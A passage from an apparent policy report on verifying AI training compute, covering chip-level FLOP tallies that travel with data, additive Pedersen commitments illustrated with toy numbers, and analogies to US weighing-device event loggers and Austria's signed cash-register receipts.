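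Answering users takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP would process about 37 trillion tokens. At four bytes per token, the text for the whole site would take up roughly 150 TB.

Some systems that answer users also pass large intermediate results between servers, so heavy traffic doesn't prove that the chips were training. Light traffic is better evidence because it rules out most ordinary large-scale training, though not training methods designed to need little communication.

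The chip could also keep a total for each type of job, using labels from the operator's software. These totals would be wrong whenever the labels were. But the operator would have to choose each label during the work, before knowing what an inspector would ask, and couldn't change the label afterwards.

### A tally that travels with the data

None of these counters connects the work to a particular model. Petrie and Aarne sketch a way to do this, in which every piece of data carries a list of the work that may have contributed to it. A part of the guarantee processor called the interlock sits between the AI chip and the network and maintains the list:

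1. The operator switches each chip off and on again to erase any stored data.
2. The interlock creates a new session ID for its chip and sets that session's FLOP count to zero. The count rises as the chip works.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock puts its whole list in front of the data. The list contains a FLOP count for every source.
4. The receiving interlock adds any sources it doesn't have yet. For the others, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

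If L[s] is the receiver's count for source s and M[s] is the count in the incoming list, the interlock replaces L[s] with max(L[s], M[s]). The compute behind a piece of data is the sum of L[s] over all sources.

The list has to keep the sources separate because data often returns to a chip that has already worked on it. For example, chip A does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back to A.

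| Event | One running tally | Separate counts |
|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 FLOP | A has 2,000 | A has {A: 2,000} |
| B receives the result and does 1,000 | B has 3,000 | B has {A: 2,000, B: 1,000} |
| A receives B's result | A has 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 | A has {A: 2,000, B: 1,000}, or 3,000 |

The true figure is 3,000. With a single tally, A would count its own 2,000 twice, and the error would grow with every exchange.

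Each source needs 16 bytes for the session ID and 12 for the FLOP count, so a list of a million sources is about 30 MB. Petrie and Aarne consider this small compared with the gigabytes that chips typically exchange. The list would be a burden if chips sent many short messages, since a thousand copies per second would come to 30 GB per second. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate devices could summarize groups of sources. For the 10,000-chip site, the whole list would be only 280 KB.

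Suppose the interlock also signs the list whenever data leaves the cluster, as they propose. If the site's operator told the truth, the finished model's certificate on day 26 would show 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The secret model's certificate on day 90 would show 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, however the operator had labeled the work. An inspector could then require a certificate for every model in large-scale use.

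The tally includes everything a chip has done since it was switched on, even work unrelated to the model. If the operator had used the chips to answer users for 64 days and then trained the declared model without restarting them, that model's certificate would also show 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. An honest operator would therefore restart its chips before each training run.

An operator could cheat by saving a half-trained model, restarting the chips and loading the model again as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne would use the logged hashes of outside data to prevent this. An auditor could inspect samples of the data and attest that people had produced it. Alternatively, the interlock could accept only data whose hash had been on public record for some time. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a delay of three months, reaching 10^27 FLOP in successive runs would take at least 30 months.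 Small amounts of data could enter without delay, as long as the interlock kept a running total of them.

The tally can also be too low. Chips may generate training examples that the operator throws away, and the European Commission's method counts these when the operator keeps others from the same batch. But a chip's work won't appear on the list if the chip never sends anything to the chips that train the model.

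Continuously streamed data causes a smaller problem, since the chip can do more work after the interlock has sent the list. The interlock would add an allowance for this work in advance and stop the stream if the chip exceeded it. The allowance doesn't accumulate, because receivers keep the highest count rather than adding counts.

Each tally starts from zero when the chip is switched on, so it is most useful alongside a lifetime work counter. The inspector could compare the sum of a chip's session tallies with the rise in its lifetime total, which would reveal any session the operator had left out.

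### Sums of hidden entries

Comparing the two records normally requires the operator to show its log entries. Additive commitments avoid this. A commitment fixes a number without revealing it, and anyone can combine several additive commitments into a commitment to the sum of their numbers.

In 2011, Alfredo Rial and George Danezis published an electricity billing scheme based on this idea, and so did Marek Jawurek, Martin Johns and Florian Kerschbaum. In both schemes, the meter signs commitments to its detailed readings. A device on the customer's side calculates the bill, and the supplier can check the result without seeing the readings or trusting the device.

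The usual form is the Pedersen commitment. To commit to a number m, the meter picks a random number r and computes

commitment = g^m · h^r mod p

Here g, h and p are public numbers, and "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. The following toy version uses g = 2, h = 3 and p = 23.

| Hour | Reading (kWh) | Random number | Commitment | Price per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 1 cent |
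| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 cents |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 1 cent |

The supplier receives only the three signed commitments. The customer then says that the total is 8 kWh and that the random numbers add up to 20. To check this, the supplier multiplies the commitments, 9 × 3 × 2 = 54, which leaves a remainder of 8 after division by 23. It then computes 2^8 · 3^20, which also leaves a remainder of 8 after division by 23, so the total is correct.

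The supplier can check the bill in a similar way by raising each commitment to the power of its price and multiplying the results. This gives 9 × 3^3 × 2 = 486, which leaves a remainder of 3. The customer reports a bill of 10 cents and a combined random number of 7 + 3 × 5 + 8 = 30. Since 2^10 · 3^30 also leaves a remainder of 3, the bill is correct too.

The toy numbers are too small to prevent cheating. A customer who claimed a total of 7 kWh and a random number of 5 would also pass, because 2^7 · 3^5 leaves a remainder of 8 too. With the much larger numbers in real systems, nobody knows a practical way to find a second pair that passes.

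An AI chip could put a commitment to each hour's work into its hash chain. After 90 days, the operator would reveal only the sum of the random numbers used in the 2,160 commitments, and the inspector would check the product of the commitments against the rise in the work counter without learning the hourly figures. Modern commitments and their random numbers take about 32 bytes each, so this would add roughly 0.6 MB per chip per year.

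The operator could also open the sum for part of the log. If the operator declared which hours on which chips belonged to a training run, the inspector could learn the run's total compute without learning how the work varied from hour to hour. Multiplying commitments also works across chips, so the operator could open one total for a whole site. The inspector could weight number formats by raising the commitments to different powers, as the supplier did to weight hours by price.

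The parties would have to agree in advance on which sums the inspector may request, because an inspector who knows the sum of entries 1 to 10 and the sum of entries 1 to 9 can subtract to find entry 10.

The arithmetic behind the commitments wraps around (after 11 in the toy example), so a dishonest operator could lower the sum by committing to a number that behaves like a negative amount. The operator can't do this if the chip's own meter makes the commitments. If the operator's software makes them, it must also supply a proof that each number lies in a permitted range. In both cases, the commitments don't show whether a label is true.

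### Event counters and event loggers in US law

Other metered devices have combined counters with logs for decades. *Specifications, Tolerances, and Other Technical Requirements for Weighing and Measuring Devices* (Baucom, Benham and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current US requirements for scales, fuel pumps and other commercial meters. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes it as Handbook 44, and many state and local authorities adopt it.

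The handbook defines two records of changes to a device's settings. An **event counter**, which can't be reset, rises by one each time somebody enters the adjustment mode and changes one or more protected settings. An **event logger** logs each change with the event counter's number, the setting, the date and time, and the new value.

In the terms used for AI chips, the event counter is a sequence counter and the event logger is an itemized log. Neither records how much fuel a pump has sold. A third record, the "nonresettable totalizer", does, and it is the closest equivalent of a work counter. The handbook requires one on dispensers that sell liquefied petroleum gas as motor fuel, but the requirement dates from 2017 and doesn't apply to older dispensers.

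The rules for liquefied petroleum gas and ammonia meters show how the handbook decides which record a device needs:

| How somebody can change the settings | Required protection |
|---|---|
| Only at the device | A physical seal, or two event counters |
| Remotely, after enabling access with hardware on site | A physical seal on that hardware, or two event counters |
| Remotely, with no barrier or only a software one such as a password | An event logger |

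Where the handbook allows two event counters, one covers calibration and the other configuration. The more detailed record is required only where someone could change the settings without touching anything an inspector could seal. This would often be true of AI chips, because operators update their firmware remotely.

An event logger doesn't have to keep every record, but it needs room for ten times as many as the device has protected settings, up to a maximum of 1,000. A meter with 20 protected settings needs room for 200 records. If somebody made 250 changes and the logger overwrote the oldest records, the event number would still show that 50 were missing. But the number has only three digits. If it restarts after 999, exactly 1,000 changes would bring it back to the same value, so an AI chip should use a longer number.

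According to Williams (2003), in *Inspecting Equipment with Audit Trails*, inspectors look up the device's sealing method in its certificate, print or copy the record, and compare its values with earlier ones. They then decide what to do, considering test results, complaints and the business's history. As with a work counter, a recorded value means little without an earlier one. Williams also describes the records as a deterrent to fraud, but gives no figures for how much fraud they have prevented or exposed.

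According to NIST (2019), the list of events has since 2016 included updates that change "metrologically significant" software, meaning software that affects compliance with the handbook. An AI chip could likewise log each update to the firmware that counts its operations. That would give an inspector a clue to the 30 percent undercount described earlier, which comparing the two records can't detect.

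### Austria's cash registers

Austria has a legal requirement that comes much closer to the combined record. Businesses can evade tax by deleting cash sales from their registers, much as an operator might delete training runs from a log. Under the Federal Law Gazette's *Cash Register Security Regulation* (2015), each register keeps a complete log of its sales and a sales counter that adds up the turnover. A separate signing unit, such as a smartcard, signs every receipt. The signed data contain:

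- the register's identification number and the serial number of the signing certificate
- the receipt's sequence number, date and time
- the amount of the sale, divided by tax rate
- the sales counter, encrypted with AES-256
- a value derived from the previous receipt's signature, which forms the chain

The customer receives all of this on the receipt, usually as a QR code. The business files the decryption key with the tax authority, so inspectors can read the sales counter but customers and competitors can't.

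Imagine three receipts in a row from a café:

| Receipt | Sale | Sales counter |
|---|---|---|
| 501 | €12 | €8,012 |
| 502 | €30 | €8,042 |
| 503 | €8 | €8,050 |

An inspector who has receipts 501 and 503 can decrypt the two totals and subtract one from the other. Turnover rose by €38, and receipt 503 accounts for €8 of that, so receipt 502 must have been for €30. If the café has deleted receipt 502 from the log, the inspector finds a missing number, a broken chain and €30 of turnover missing from the log.

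An inspector can also ask the business to ring up a zero-euro sale. The receipt contains the current total and works like a signed reading, except that the inspector watches the register produce it instead of sending a nonce. The business must also export its log for any period the inspector chooses.

At the end of each month, the Austrian register also saves its total in the chained log as a signed receipt for zero euros. The business must check and keep the December receipt. A later wording of the rule, reproduced by the Austrian Federal Economic Chamber (WKO), also requires the business to print it.

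If the signing unit fails and no other register is available, the regulation lets the business continue to issue receipts marked "security device failed". Once the unit works again, the register creates a signed receipt for zero euros to cover those receipts. The business must report any failure that is more than temporary. An AI chip could similarly mark the work it did during a fault, although an operator might then cause faults on purpose.

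The sales counter is less secure than the work counter proposed for AI chips. The sales counter is part of the register. The register calculates and encrypts the total before passing it to the signing unit, which signs whatever total it receives. The register also treats a cancelled sale as a transaction, which presumably lowers the total. A sale that nobody enters appears in neither the total nor the log.

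Customers provide the main protection against these weaknesses. Austrian law requires them to take their receipts when they leave, which puts signed copies of the record outside the business's control. If an owner restored an old copy of the register's memory to erase an afternoon's sales, that afternoon's receipts would not match the new log. AI chips have no customers to take receipts, so inspectors would have to collect signed heads themselves or have the chips send them to someone outside the operator's control.

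### How well the Austrian system has worked

Members of the Austrian parliament asked in March 2026 about owners who run a cash register as a virtual machine and restore it to an earlier snapshot. The finance minister, Marterbauer (2026), replied that signed chains and the duty to take receipts ensure that the authorities detect any manipulation. This seems too confident, because an inspector would need at least one receipt from the erased period to discover the fraud.

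The minister also gave figures for inspections and penalties:

| Year | Checks | Penalty decisions | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 14,943 | 247 | €490,625 |
| 2021 | 10,451 | 172 | €441,200 |
| 2022 | 9,699 | 160 | €377,100 |
| 2023 | 11,465 | 578 | €715,230 |
| 2024 | 16,299 | 588 | €927,010 |
| 2025 | 13,290 | 635 | €890,070 |

Penalty decisions roughly quadrupled between 2022 and 2025, while the number of checks rose by 37 percent. Checks were far more common before the pandemic, with 34,506 in 2019. The rise in penalties could reflect more cheating, better detection or stricter treatment of minor faults. Parliament had asked for separate figures on formal errors, technical defects and proven manipulation, but the minister didn't provide them. Some of the decisions also involved other tax offences.

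Marterbauer cites an official 2021 evaluation, which found that the government had fully implemented the measures. Full implementation doesn't show that the measures reduced fraud, and his ministry plans no further evaluation. Austria's experience is therefore good evidence that a country can require such records from a very large number of businesses, but weak evidence about how much cheating the requirement prevents.

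Austria doesn't require independent laboratories to certify cash registers. The minister said certification would have taken too long to introduce and, with 400,000 businesses, would have been too much work for the laboratories. Certification should be easier for AI chips, because a few companies design most of them and a laboratory could test each design once. The laboratory would still have to check that the chips an operator installs match the design it tested.
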